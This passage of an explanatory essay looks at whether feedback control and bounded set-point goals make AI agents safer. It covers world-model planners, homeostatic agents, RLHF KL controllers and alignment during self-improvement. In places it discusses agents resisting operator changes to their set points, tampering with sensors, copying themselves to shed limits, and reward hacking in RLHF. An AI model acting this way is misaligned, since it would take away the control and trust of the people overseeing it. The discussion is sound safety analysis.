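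In his slides, LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model predictive control (MPC). He would use reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't have the predicted outcome, to adjust the world model or the *critic*, a trained part that estimates future costs. His main complaint is that reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of trials, whereas a 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. An agent with a good world model could attempt a new task without any training on it.

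The drone races are evidence against LeCun's advice as a general rule, because the trained policy was faster and more reliable on the real drone than either MPC controller. But that policy could only race, and the advice makes more sense for machines whose tasks keep changing, especially if those tasks are hard to simulate well.

LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which aims to build agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails". The company intends to work in areas where reliability and safety matter most, including industrial process control, robotics and healthcare.

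### A robot arm that plans from pictures

Assran, Bardes and colleagues tested this kind of planning on real robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a Meta study that LeCun co-wrote. JEPA stands for *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, LeCun's preferred kind of world model. It predicts a representation of a future scene instead of every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

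Training had two stages. In the first, a network with up to 1 billion parameters learned to fill in hidden parts of more than a million hours of internet video. This taught it nothing about the effects of a robot's commands, so the researchers froze it and trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, to predict those effects. The second stage used less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of its movements. The recordings included both successes and failures, without labels.

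An operator sets a task by giving the system a picture of the goal. The planner looks for the action that minimises

| predicted representation after the action − representation of the goal picture |

The planner samples 800 possible actions, keeps the best, samples new ones near those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm carries out the chosen action, the camera takes another picture, and the planner starts again.

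Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs whose robots did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that had learned to imitate robot movements from more than a million recordings. Before the comparison, they fine-tuned Octo on the same robot data that V-JEPA 2 used. The table shows success rates across 20 attempts at each task.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 (plans) | Octo (imitates) |
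|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Twenty attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about each figure, but the planner clearly did better on most tasks that involved an object. Octo dates from 2024, so the result is weaker evidence about newer trained policies.

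People also did some of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and the system switched between goals on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

Planning each action took 16 seconds on one graphics processor, or nearly five minutes for the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task. Planning with Cosmos, a video-generation model, was much slower, at 4 minutes per action, and never completed a pick-and-place task. Assran and colleagues suggest that training a policy inside the world model could give the planner a better starting point, which would combine training with planning.

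The planner's objective included only the distance to the goal, with no guardrail. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 cm, but they did so because larger movements were unusual in the training data and the model's predictions for them were less trustworthy. The study is good evidence that planning with a learned model can work on simple tasks, but it provides no evidence on whether guardrails would hold.

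### Faster planning and brittle models

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, made this sort of planning much cheaper. Their model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Training a JEPA is difficult because a network can reach zero prediction error by giving every picture the same representation, which is useless for planning. LeWorldModel's training therefore minimises

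prediction error + λ × (penalty for representations that are not well spread out)

and λ is the only setting that needs much tuning. A full plan takes less than a second, up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained vision network.

All the results came from simulations. LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM at pushing a block to a target and at moving a two-jointed arm, but slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions. It also did worse at the simplest task, moving between two rooms.

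*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by an overlapping team, compared planning with imitation. Planning with LeWorldModel succeeded in 94 percent of block-pushing attempts, while a policy that imitated expert movements succeeded in 75 percent. On the cube task, imitation succeeded in 84 percent of attempts, compared with 72 percent for planning with LeWorldModel and 86 percent for planning with DINO-WM, another learned model. Planning with a learned model was therefore not reliably better than acting from training, even in conditions close to the training data.

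The benchmark also tested the effect of changing the scene's appearance. In this set of block-pushing tests, LeWorldModel succeeded 50.8 percent of the time with nothing changed. A different background colour cut this to 6 percent, a different block colour to 22 percent, and a different block shape to 12 percent. DINO-WM lost little when the agent or the block changed colour, but it succeeded only 20 percent of the time with nothing changed. Sensitivity to appearance is a serious weakness in a system that people hope will be more dependable than a trained policy.

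An agent could perhaps detect that its world model no longer fits and stop. LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply when objects made physically impossible jumps to random positions. But it rose much less, and not statistically significantly, when an object changed colour. An alarm based on prediction error might therefore miss the kind of change that harms planning most. In the benchmark, prediction error was also a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) similarly reports that the largest improvement in one-step accuracy brought the smallest improvement in planning.

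### What AMI Labs had shown by late 2026

V-JEPA 2 came from Meta, and LeWorldModel came mostly from university researchers, so neither is an AMI Labs product. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that AMI Labs had raised $1.03 billion, employed about a dozen people and had no product. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, as saying in September that it was in a "research and building phase". AMI Labs had explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, but was not discussing its product plans. Neither report describes an AMI agent working under guardrails.

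*WARP-JEPA* (2026) tests planners with two to four levels on simulated tasks. These planners are an early version of the hierarchy in LeCun's Paris example. In October LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in which a small model represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. Such a representation would be useful for planning but wouldn't make an agent safe.

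### How a plan can pass its guardrails and still be dangerous

In his 2024 slides, LeCun promises systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The seedling example shows how a guardrail can fail even if the planner obeys it perfectly. Suppose a learned model predicts that the room keeps 95 percent of its warmth at each step, when it actually keeps 90. The model then predicts that an unheated room will cool only to 14.25 degrees, above the limit. The planner leaves the heater off, the room falls to 13.5 degrees, and the seedlings die. MPC measures the temperature again and plans a new route to 20 degrees, but replanning corrects only errors that can still be undone.

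Searching for the best plan makes model errors more dangerous. The planner picks whichever plan the model rates best, so it tends to pick plans that the model overrates. V-JEPA 2's planner considers about 8,000 candidates for each action. If the model wrongly rated one candidate in a thousand as both safe and excellent, about eight of these would appear in each search and pull it towards them. A similar problem may explain why a planner called TD-MPC2 succeeded in only 12 percent of the benchmark's block-pushing attempts after training on fixed data. Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose unfamiliar actions whose results its predictor misjudged.

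In LeCun's design, the world model can predict a range of possible outcomes when it is uncertain, and the planner can prepare for the worst of them. If the model predicted that the room would keep between 88 and 96 percent of its warmth, the planner would add 0.8 units of heat in the first step. The real room would then stay at 14.3 degrees, and the seedlings would survive. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) reports high success rates from planning with a model that represents uncertainty, especially when the agent can see only part of its surroundings.

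This works as long as the true outcome lies within the predicted range, which is hardest to ensure in situations unlike the training data. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a bound in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* that links a model's training error to how much worse its plans are than the best ones. Such bounds give some reassurance about familiar situations, but usually not about a factory that has changed since training.

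A planner can also fail by not looking far enough ahead. V-JEPA 2 planned one action at a time, which mattered little because the arm finished each movement before starting the next. But a one-step guardrail would let the machine on the track speed up until even full braking could not stop it in time. The planner needs either a longer horizon or the backup monitor's rule, which allows only actions that leave the machine able to stop safely. A longer horizon requires predicting further ahead, where both V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel are less accurate.

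### Writing the guardrail

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to define what counts as dangerous. LeCun describes guardrails as "immutable", meaning nothing the agent learns can change them. This stops later training from weakening a guardrail, but it also preserves any mistakes in it. In a chemical plant, many limits are easy to write because they concern measurable quantities such as pressure and temperature. This makes industrial process control a sensible early target for AMI Labs. A household robot that must not frighten a child would probably need a trained classifier to recognise fear, with the same weaknesses as the classifiers in text filters.

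A guardrail also covers only what the world model represents. LeWorldModel is encouraging for simple physical limits. In the block-pushing task, probes trained to read positions from its representations gave readings that correlated at least 0.97 with the true positions. A rule such as "keep the block away from the edge" could use these readings. But pictures decoded from the model's predictions for the cube task partly lost finer details, such as the angle of the gripper. Even a planner that strictly enforced a limit on that angle would be relying on poor measurements of it.

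This is a particular concern for JEPAs because they gain much of their efficiency by leaving out unpredictable details. Some of these details matter a great deal, such as the movements of a toddler in a kitchen. The position of each leaf on a tree is just as hard to predict but makes no difference to safety, so the model can't learn which details to keep from prediction error alone.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that a training method closely related to LeWorldModel's can recover the true variables behind sensor data. The proof covers worlds whose rules stay the same over time and in which chance enters as added noise. If a real environment met these conditions, engineers could in principle attach a guardrail to any of those variables, but homes full of people probably don't meet them.

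Engineers could also check plans with a separate safety filter that uses a simpler, verified model. LeCun's design uses the same world model to find good plans and to check that they are safe, so a single error can make a dangerous plan look both effective and safe. A separate model would be less likely to have the same error, much as the X-29 aircraft's analog backups did not share the software of its digital channels.

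### Agents built on language models

LeCun's division between agents that plan and agents that only react is too sharp for current language models. A coding agent works in a closed loop when it writes a plan, runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. Richens and colleagues proved that capable multi-step agents contain world models. Their proof may not apply exactly to language models, but it makes LeCun's general claim that these agents have "no way to imagine the effect of actions" hard to defend.

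LeCun's 2024 slides also argue that mistakes accumulate as a language model writes. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1 percent, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct only 37 percent of the time. But the formula assumes that mistakes can never be corrected, which is false for an agent that tests and revises its work. Errors also accumulate when a world model predicts several steps ahead, and planners handle this similarly, by observing the result and planning again.

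In his 2024 slides, LeCun listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models were not good for. By 2026, his slides showed that he accepted that AI could write code and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but he asked why it still couldn't clear a dinner table. His argument about capability now rests mainly on tasks in the physical world.

His argument about controllability would hold even if language models planned well. In his design, the predictions, the goal and the guardrails are separate parts, so an operator can apply a limit to every plan before the agent acts. A language model has no such parts, and a rule in its prompt is just more text, which it may not follow. Its written plan may also differ from what determines its actions.

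However, a guardrail cost is hard to define for much of the work that language-model agents do. A planner can measure the distance between a robot arm and a person, but it is much less clear what it should measure in the predicted consequences of an email to a customer.

The two approaches can work together. ReGuard combined a learned safety monitor with language models steering a simulated car. Assran and colleagues want to connect their world model to a language model so that operators can describe a goal in words instead of supplying a picture. The planner could then keep the arm away from people while carrying out the instruction, but someone would still have to judge whether the instruction was safe.

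## Are agents that hold quantities at set points safer than agents that maximise?

LeCun's guardrails limit an agent that otherwise minimises its objective function as far as it can. Another proposal is to have the agent hold a quantity at a set point instead of maximising it. Such an agent can stop when the quantity reaches the set point, whereas a maximiser always has more to gain. Advocates argue that set-point agents therefore have less reason to go to extremes.

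Suppose two agents each heat a copy of the room, and it is 0 degrees outside. The maximiser earns a point for every degree of warmth. The set-point agent loses (20 − T)²/2 points, where T is the temperature it maintains. Both also pay cT²/2 points for heat, so c sets the price of heat. The best temperatures are

maximiser: T = 1/c

set-point agent: T = 20/(1 + c)

| Price of heat, c | Maximiser | Set-point agent |
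|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 degrees | 19.05 degrees |
| 0.005 | 200 degrees | 19.90 degrees |
| 0.0005 | 2,000 degrees | 19.99 degrees |

At the highest price the two agents behave almost identically, so an operator who tested them only at that price would have little reason to prefer either. Their behaviour differs when heat gets cheaper, perhaps because the agent has found a better way to produce it. Greater ability makes the maximiser's behaviour more extreme, whereas it helps the set-point agent stay closer to its set point.

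This safety comes from the shape of the score, and developers could train a neural network on either score. They could therefore borrow bounded goals from control engineering and still use training. Bounded goals don't help if the set point itself is extreme, since an agent told to hold the room at 2,000 degrees would try to do so.

### Controlling what is perceived

In a 1973 book, the medical physicist William Powers presented a theory of all behaviour based on set points. According to his *perceptual control theory*, living things control their perceptions rather than their actions, which they vary to keep those perceptions close to internal targets. The room's controller similarly holds the thermometer reading steady by varying the heat with the weather.

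Powers arranged these loops in a hierarchy, where higher loops act by setting the targets of lower ones. Someone who wants to feel cold water on their lips has to tilt a cup, so a high-level loop for the sensation sets a target for the angle of the wrist, and lower loops control the muscles. In Rodney Brooks's layered robots, by contrast, a higher layer interrupts the lower one and takes over.

*Implementation of a Perceptual Controller for an Inverted Pendulum Robot* (Johnson, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared such a hierarchy with LQR, the feedback rule that minimises a quadratic cost. The task was to balance a pendulum upright on a moving cart. Only the top loop gets its set point from outside. It compares that set point with the position of the pendulum's weight and chooses a target speed for the weight. The second loop turns this speed into a target for the gap between cart and weight,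 the third turns the gap into a target speed for the cart, and the last chooses the force.

In simulation, the hierarchy reached a new position more slowly than LQR but overshot less. When a steady force pushed the cart for 1.5 seconds, the LQR system took nearly 6 seconds to settle again, while the cart hardly moved under the hierarchy. On a real two-wheeled Lego robot, the hierarchy kept the tilt within about 2 degrees, while under LQR it swung by about 5. The hierarchy also recovered from pushes of more than 15 cm, though one recovery took over 25 seconds, and a large enough change of set point made the robot fall over.

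Johnson and colleagues tuned the controllers by hand and acknowledge that better tuning might change the result. When their equations are written out in full, the four loops amount to a weighted sum of measurements, as in LQR, plus a limited running total of past errors, which the LQR controller lacked. Part of the hierarchy's advantage against a steady push may therefore also come from this running total, which is an ordinary integral term.

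*Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm* (Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin, 2021) tested two levels of feedback loops on an arm with four motors. The upper loops used a camera and a drawing tablet to control the position, pressure and angle of a pen. They ran 30 times a second and set target values for the lower loops, which ran 200 times a second and controlled quantities such as the arm's reach and height. The arm could still reach and follow targets, without retraining or reprogramming, when the researchers blocked its wrist, tilted the tablet, lengthened its hand with a tool or rotated the camera. However, it was slow and imprecise, partly because its components were cheap.

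This robustness has a drawback for safety. The arm worked around its blocked wrist because the loops treat anything that increases the error as a disturbance, which would include a person holding the arm back. The better a controller is at rejecting disturbances, the less an operator can influence it by obstructing it, so the operator has to change the set point or cut the power.

It therefore matters who controls the set point. In an engineer's diagram, the set point comes from outside, as when a driver sets the cruise control. Henry Yin of Duke University thinks cybernetics was wrong to view animals this way, according to the blog post *Henry Yin on what the cyberneticists got wrong*. He argues that a brain generates its own set points, and that an outside observer can't see which variable the brain is controlling. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems*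 likewise describes setting one's own goals as a basic fact of animal life.

Yin may well be right about animals, but that would be a reason not to copy them too closely. An operator can turn the heating down because its set point comes from outside the system. A machine that generated its own targets could be an excellent model of a brain and still give an operator no way to change those targets.

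### Several needs at once

Animals also have many set points at once, and Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, thinks this keeps them moderate. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes agents based on *homeostasis*, the way an organism keeps quantities such as temperature and hunger within healthy ranges. Eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink, so an agent shouldn't be able to trade one need freely against another.

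A simple version of the idea penalises an agent by

w₁ × (error in need 1)² + w₂ × (error in need 2)² + …

where each w is the importance of that need. Suppose two needs have equal weight, and the agent is 20 units short of food and 2 units short of water. One more unit of food lowers the penalty from 404 to 365, while one more unit of water lowers it only to 401. The agent goes for food first, and switches to water when the shortages are about equal. If the score were just the sum of food and water, a unit of either would be worth the same however much the agent already had, and the agent could spend all its time collecting whichever was easier.

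Pihlakas expects agents that hold quantities at set points to finish a task and rest, and to accept new targets or a shutdown without much resistance. The room's proportional controller accepts new targets because it only compares the present reading with the present set point. But an agent that plans ahead may resist them. If it judges the future by its current target of 20 degrees, it can predict that an operator who changes the target to 18 will leave the room 2 degrees too cold, so it has a reason to stop the operator. Pihlakas proposes designing the agent to assume that its set points may change, but adds that the details still need working out and testing.

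A need that the agent can't satisfy creates another problem. Its squared error stays large, so the agent keeps working on that need and neglects others. Pihlakas suggests that an agent must sometimes give up on such a need, but it is hard to say when. An agent that gives up too easily will drop its safety goals when they become inconvenient.

Researchers have trained simulated agents to hold quantities at set points. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), the agents move around a grid where staying at the best place for one need lets the others run down. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an agent learned where to find its resources and kept their levels close to their set points. These agents had no opportunity to do anything drastic, so the results show that training can produce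 homeostatic behaviour, but not that such agents would be safe.

### Set points written in a prompt

A language model given a description of a set point may not act on it for long. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, on four simple tasks. Each task had ten runs of 100 steps. At every step the model read the current numbers and chose how much to consume or harvest.

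Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to hold near a target. With two quantities, each with a target of 100 and random fluctuations, they often began well and then lost control of one. In one run, GPT-4o-mini kept both close to their targets for about 40 steps, then consumed too much of the second and finished 227 units above its target. In another, it kept the first quantity within about 10 units of its target in the reported steps, but raised its consumption of the second by 5 units at almost every step, from 15 to 325, and finished 10,978 units above the target.

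A one-line controller would have avoided this by consuming just enough to reach the target, and nothing when the level was already above it. Only chance could then have pushed a quantity too high.

The models failed differently on the other tasks. In one run of a task that required collecting two goods and keeping them balanced, Claude 3.5 Haiku collected only the first good from the eleventh step on, and finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. An explicit hint about balance helped, but GPT-4o-mini still finished one run with 125 units of one good and 1,105 of the other. In a harvesting task, GPT-4o-mini kept repeating the amounts 2, 3 and 4 even when the stock was full, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much for the stock to regrow well.

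Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway maximiser. One of the possible causes they suggest is that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions. Copying seems to explain some of the results better than maximising does. The series 15, 20, 25, 30 is easy for a text predictor to continue, and a maximiser would have harvested more than 2, 3 and 4 from a full stock. Whatever the cause, the models drifted away from a goal that was still in their context.

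The study is weak evidence about how often this happens, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected runs to illustrate the failures and reported no overall failure rates. The leading models of 2026 are also far more capable and may do much better. But newer agents can still fail to act on an error signal. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) read the full records of 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence of the mistake was in the record before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases, or about 63 percent of all the failed runs, no agent acted on it.

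These results suggest that it is safer to put the set point in a separate controller than to describe it in a prompt. A few lines of code could cap the model's consumption at the amount needed to reach the set point, even if the model requested more. This works for quantities that a program can measure.

### Acting to avoid surprise

*Active inference*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes set points in terms of probability. The agent has a model of what it will observe, which gives a high probability to the observations it prefers. The agent acts to bring those observations about. The *surprise* of an observation is −log p, where p is its probability under the model.

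Suppose an agent in the heated room expects temperatures that follow a bell curve around 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1. The surprise of a temperature T is then

(T − 20)²/2 + a constant

which is the set-point agent's penalty from the start of this section. A narrower bell curve means a stricter set point. Because the agent works with probabilities, it can also value actions that teach it something, such as testing the heater before a cold night.

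*Hierarchical generative modelling for autonomous robots* (2023) applied related ideas to robots that carried a box between tables and pressed a button to open a door. The system used established tools, including model predictive control and reinforcement learning, so the work is not a clean test of active inference against either.

*AXIOM* (2025) provides a more direct comparison. It describes a game-playing agent, also called AXIOM, that the company VERSES developed with university researchers and that uses no neural network. One part of the agent groups pixels into objects, each with a position, colour and shape, and another sorts the objects into types. A third describes movement as a set of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing. The last learns when an object will switch patterns, for example when a ball comes close to a paddle. AXIOM adds a new pattern when no existing one explains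 the movement it detects, and every 500 frames it tries to merge patterns that do the same job. To choose its moves, it simulates several possible futures and picks the actions with the best combination of expected reward and expected information.

The developers compared AXIOM with two deep-learning agents: BBF, which has no model of the game, and DreamerV3, which learns one. Each agent played ten simple games for 10,000 steps, and the developers averaged the scores over ten runs. The table gives the agents' sizes, their computing time on one graphics processor, and three of the scores.

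| | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers | 0.3 to 1.6 million | 6.5 million | 420 million |
| Learning time per step | 18 ms | 135 ms | 221 ms |
| Planning time per step | 252 to 534 ms | none | 823 ms |
| Score on Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Score on Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Score on Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three in six games and tied for the highest in two. Its developers write that it matched or beat both rivals in every game, but it scored below both on Cross and Drive. AXIOM spent much less time learning than BBF, but planning made each step slower overall. The developers also confirmed that the rivals improved with more practice on games where they had seemed to play at random, so the result is about how quickly the agents learn.

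VERSES designed both the agent and the games. The games feature single-coloured objects that move along smooth paths and interact only occasionally, which is close to what AXIOM assumes about the world. Good results on games that someone else designed would be stronger evidence.

The results also give little support to active inference. A version of AXIOM that did not use expected information scored higher on average in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. AXIOM's built-in assumptions about objects probably explain more of its success. Its preferred observations are rewards, so it is designed to collect points much as other game-playing agents are. The experiment therefore does not test whether bounded goals are safer.

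AXIOM is still a good example of why interpretability is useful. People can read its objects' positions and colours directly, and can plot where on the screen it predicts it will gain or lose points. In one game it predicted a penalty at the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball. When the developers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated them as new types of object and had to relearn how they moved. The developers identified the part responsible and made it rely on shape instead, which restored AXIOM's performance. It would be harder to find and fix the equivalent fault in a network with 420 million weights.

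### Walls around the paperclips

A set-point agent can still go to extremes to make sure it stays at its set point. One commenter on Pihlakas's article imagines an AI whose only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. Once they are there, it could build a fortress around the bin to make them slightly more likely to stay. Making the AI lazy might not help, because it could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness.

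Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, but replies that making the copy would take resources and that a well-designed agent would have other needs competing with the fortress. Whoever ordered the paperclips will probably also come to collect them. Pihlakas considers homeostasis necessary for safety but not sufficient.

How much the reply helps depends on the cost of protection. Suppose the room averages 20 degrees, but the weather makes it vary with a variance of 1, so the set-point agent loses half a point on average. Each layer of insulation halves the variance, so the first saves 0.25 points, the second 0.125, and so on. If a layer costs 0.01 points, the agent stops after five. If insulation becomes a thousand times cheaper, it stops after fifteen. A thousandfold fall in the price of heat would make the maximiser's room a thousand times hotter, so the bounded goal still makes a large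 difference in this example.

But the agent stops adding layers only because insulation costs something, and a fall in price makes it add many more if the layers are less effective. If n layers cut the variance to 1/(n + 1) instead of halving it each time, the same fall in price takes the agent from 6 layers to 223. If resources were almost free, an agent with a bounded goal could still cover a great deal of land with walls.

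The sensor is another weak point, because a set-point agent holds the reading at its target, whatever the room's actual temperature. A heater can't exploit this because it can only add heat. A robot with hands could hold a warm cup against the thermometer, which takes far less energy than heating a room, and it would then have a reason to keep people away from the thermometer. Maximisers have the same incentive to tamper with their scores, so they are no safer in this respect, but a set point alone won't stop a capable agent from tampering with its sensor.

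*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* objects more broadly that feedback itself is the danger. An open-loop system can't improve its plans by watching their results, so a person has to do it and has a chance to notice when something is wrong. The article proposes restricting autonomous closed-loop AI, though it concedes that someone could easily build a closed loop out of open-loop parts. A commenter points out that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s. The limits on how far and how fast those systems can change their settings probably protect people more than the set points do.

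Learning would also make a hierarchy of loops harder to interpret. Johnson and colleagues chose what each of their four loops controlled, so an engineer can trace a fall back to the loop that caused it. Powers proposed that organisms build their hierarchies by random trial and error, much as Ashby's homeostat searched for its settings. A loop built this way might control a mixture of signals that has no name. Supporters of the theory would look for the controlled variable by disturbing one quantity at a time and checking whether the system counteracts the change. That is practical for a robot arm with eight loops, but probably not for a large network, where nobody has a list of the quantities to try.

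None of these experiments gave an agent an easy way to tamper with its sensor or shield what it controls from outside disturbances. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by having a capable model control the temperature of a simulated room, with a thermometer it can reach and insulation it can order. If models told to hold the room at 20 degrees tampered with the thermometer or hoarded insulation as often as models told to make it as warm as possible, the case for bounded goals would be much weaker.

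## Can feedback keep an AI system on course while it is being trained or is improving itself?

Training can change an agent's goals, so a well-chosen set point is of little use if later training erases it. Developers already use feedback controllers to hold some quantities steady during training, such as how far a language model has moved from its starting point. Doing the same for a system's values is much harder, mainly because nobody has a good sensor for them. Evidence from 2026 suggests that one of the best available substitutes for such a sensor is getting worse.

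### A controller inside RLHF

RLHF rewards a model for answers that people prefer and subtracts from that reward β times the model's distance from the starting model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a feedback controller to set β in some experiments. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style.

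The distance is the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over text that the tuned model writes, of

log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the starting model)

At a divergence of 10, the tuned model typically gives its own text about 22,000 times the probability that the starting model would. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so this is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

A fixed β is open-loop control. Two training runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances, which made them hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target distance and adjusted β as training went on:

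error = (measured distance − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 and the measured distance is 12, the error is 0.2 and β rises by 2 percent. The error is capped at 0.2, so a distance of 30 would also raise β by 2 percent. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates. A run had about 1,950 batches of text, so if β changed once per batch, the controller had plenty of time to find the right value but could not respond quickly to a sudden change.

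Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller because each change in β is proportional to the error. It is closer to integral control by the definitions used for the heated room, because β keeps all its earlier changes and stops moving only when the error is zero. The distance can therefore settle only at the target.

The penalty is useful because a model trained without it to sound positive wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!", which the reward model scored highly. But the controller measures only how much the model has changed, so the model can change by the right amount and still become much worse.

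One of Ziegler and colleagues' runs went wrong in this way. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, while the penalty still kept the text natural. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit passages very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. As with Ashby's backwards autopilot, every correction made the error bigger. The raters could see that something was wrong but had no way to stop the training, and the researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The researchers suggested a mechanism like the cord in Toyota's factories that any worker can pull to stop the production line.

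Human ratings are also a noisy sensor. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts, two of them agreed about 60 percent of the time, while a researcher and a hired rater agreed only about 40 percent of the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the trained model's versions to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, and the researchers suspect that raters liked this because copied sentences are quick to check.

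Researchers have kept using the penalty but changed how they control it. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive β but still discarded every run that ended with a divergence above 20, because such runs tended to get their reward through repetition. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β for each training example in a method that learns from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) instead weakens the penalty wherever the starting model's predictions are uncertain, which helped a small model learn to add longer numbers. Its argument exposes a weakness in the set point, because staying close to the starting model is sensible only where that model was already good.

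### Putting a price on danger

Developers can also set a limit on some measured harm during training, such as how often a robot bumps into things. The usual method puts a price λ on the harm and trains the policy to maximise its reward minus λ times the cost. After each round of training, the price changes:

new λ = old λ + K × (cost − limit)

and λ never goes below zero. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that this is integral control, and that it oscillates as badly tuned integral controllers do.

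For example, suppose the limit is 50 and the cost starts there with λ at 0. In every round, the search for reward pushes the cost up by 10 and each unit of λ pushes it down by 1, so the cost holds steady when λ is 10. With K = 0.1, the cost climbs to 82 before λ reaches 10. Because the cost is still above 50, λ keeps rising, and it is about 20 by the time the cost is back at the limit. The cost then falls to about 18, λ drops, and the cycle repeats without the swings ever dying out.

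Adding a proportional term with a gain of 0.5 makes λ respond to the current cost as well as the running total. The cost then peaks at about 65 and comes within 1 unit of the limit by the fourteenth round.

Stooke and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards, which often lie in the way. With only the integral term, the cost overshot or oscillated in most of the tasks. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and the robots still earned high rewards. A large integral gain could also stop the oscillation, but the penalty on cost then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less. Adding a derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give people more time to step in.

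*Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between the PID version and the ordinary method, even after a lot of tuning. The paper was promoting a rival method, so its researchers may have missed better settings for the PID version. In one task with a simulated car, the PID version's average safety penalty was 13.7 per attempt, but the worst 1 percent of attempts had penalties of 83 or more. The controller adjusts training to correct an average, and it does nothing during an attempt that is going badly. The rival method gives the policy its remaining safety budget as an input. Its average penalty was 0.2, and at least 99 percent of its attempts had no penalty.

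### Steering instead of aiming

Each of these controllers regulates one number during one training run. In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) proposes applying the same principle to a system that keeps changing after its first training. RSI stands for *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system builds better versions of itself. *Alignment* means that the system's aims match what people want from it.

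Millidge imagines a world with rockets but no concept of feedback. Its engineers try to reach Mars by launching a rocket in exactly the right direction and letting it coast. Turbulence shifts the angle slightly, and the rocket misses by millions of kilometres. Physicists conclude that nobody can reach Mars. Their calculations are right, but real spacecraft measure their course and correct it in flight, so the launch does not have to be perfect.

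Millidge thinks much of the theory about self-improving AI makes the same mistake of assuming that developers must load exactly the right values into the first system and hope they survive every later change. Millidge agrees that this approach would fail. With feedback, the first system would only need to start close enough for later corrections to work, and Millidge thinks some existing models, such as Claude, may already be close enough. The controller could also be much simpler than the system it controls, as a thermostat is much simpler than the movement of air in a room.

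The plan has four requirements:

- **Sensors** that detect misalignment quickly, such as behavioural tests and tools for reading a network's activations. Developers have complete access to a model's weights and code, but they would need much better tools to make sense of them.
- **Actuators** that move a misaligned system back, such as further training or activation steering. An actuator can be crude, but turning it up must reliably push the system in the intended direction.
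- **A target** that someone can define mathematically, together with a measure of the distance from it.
- **A short delay** between a change and its correction. The heated room showed how much harm one late reading can do, but developers have an option that the room's owner lacks. They can pause the system after each round of improvement, test it, correct it, and only then let it continue.

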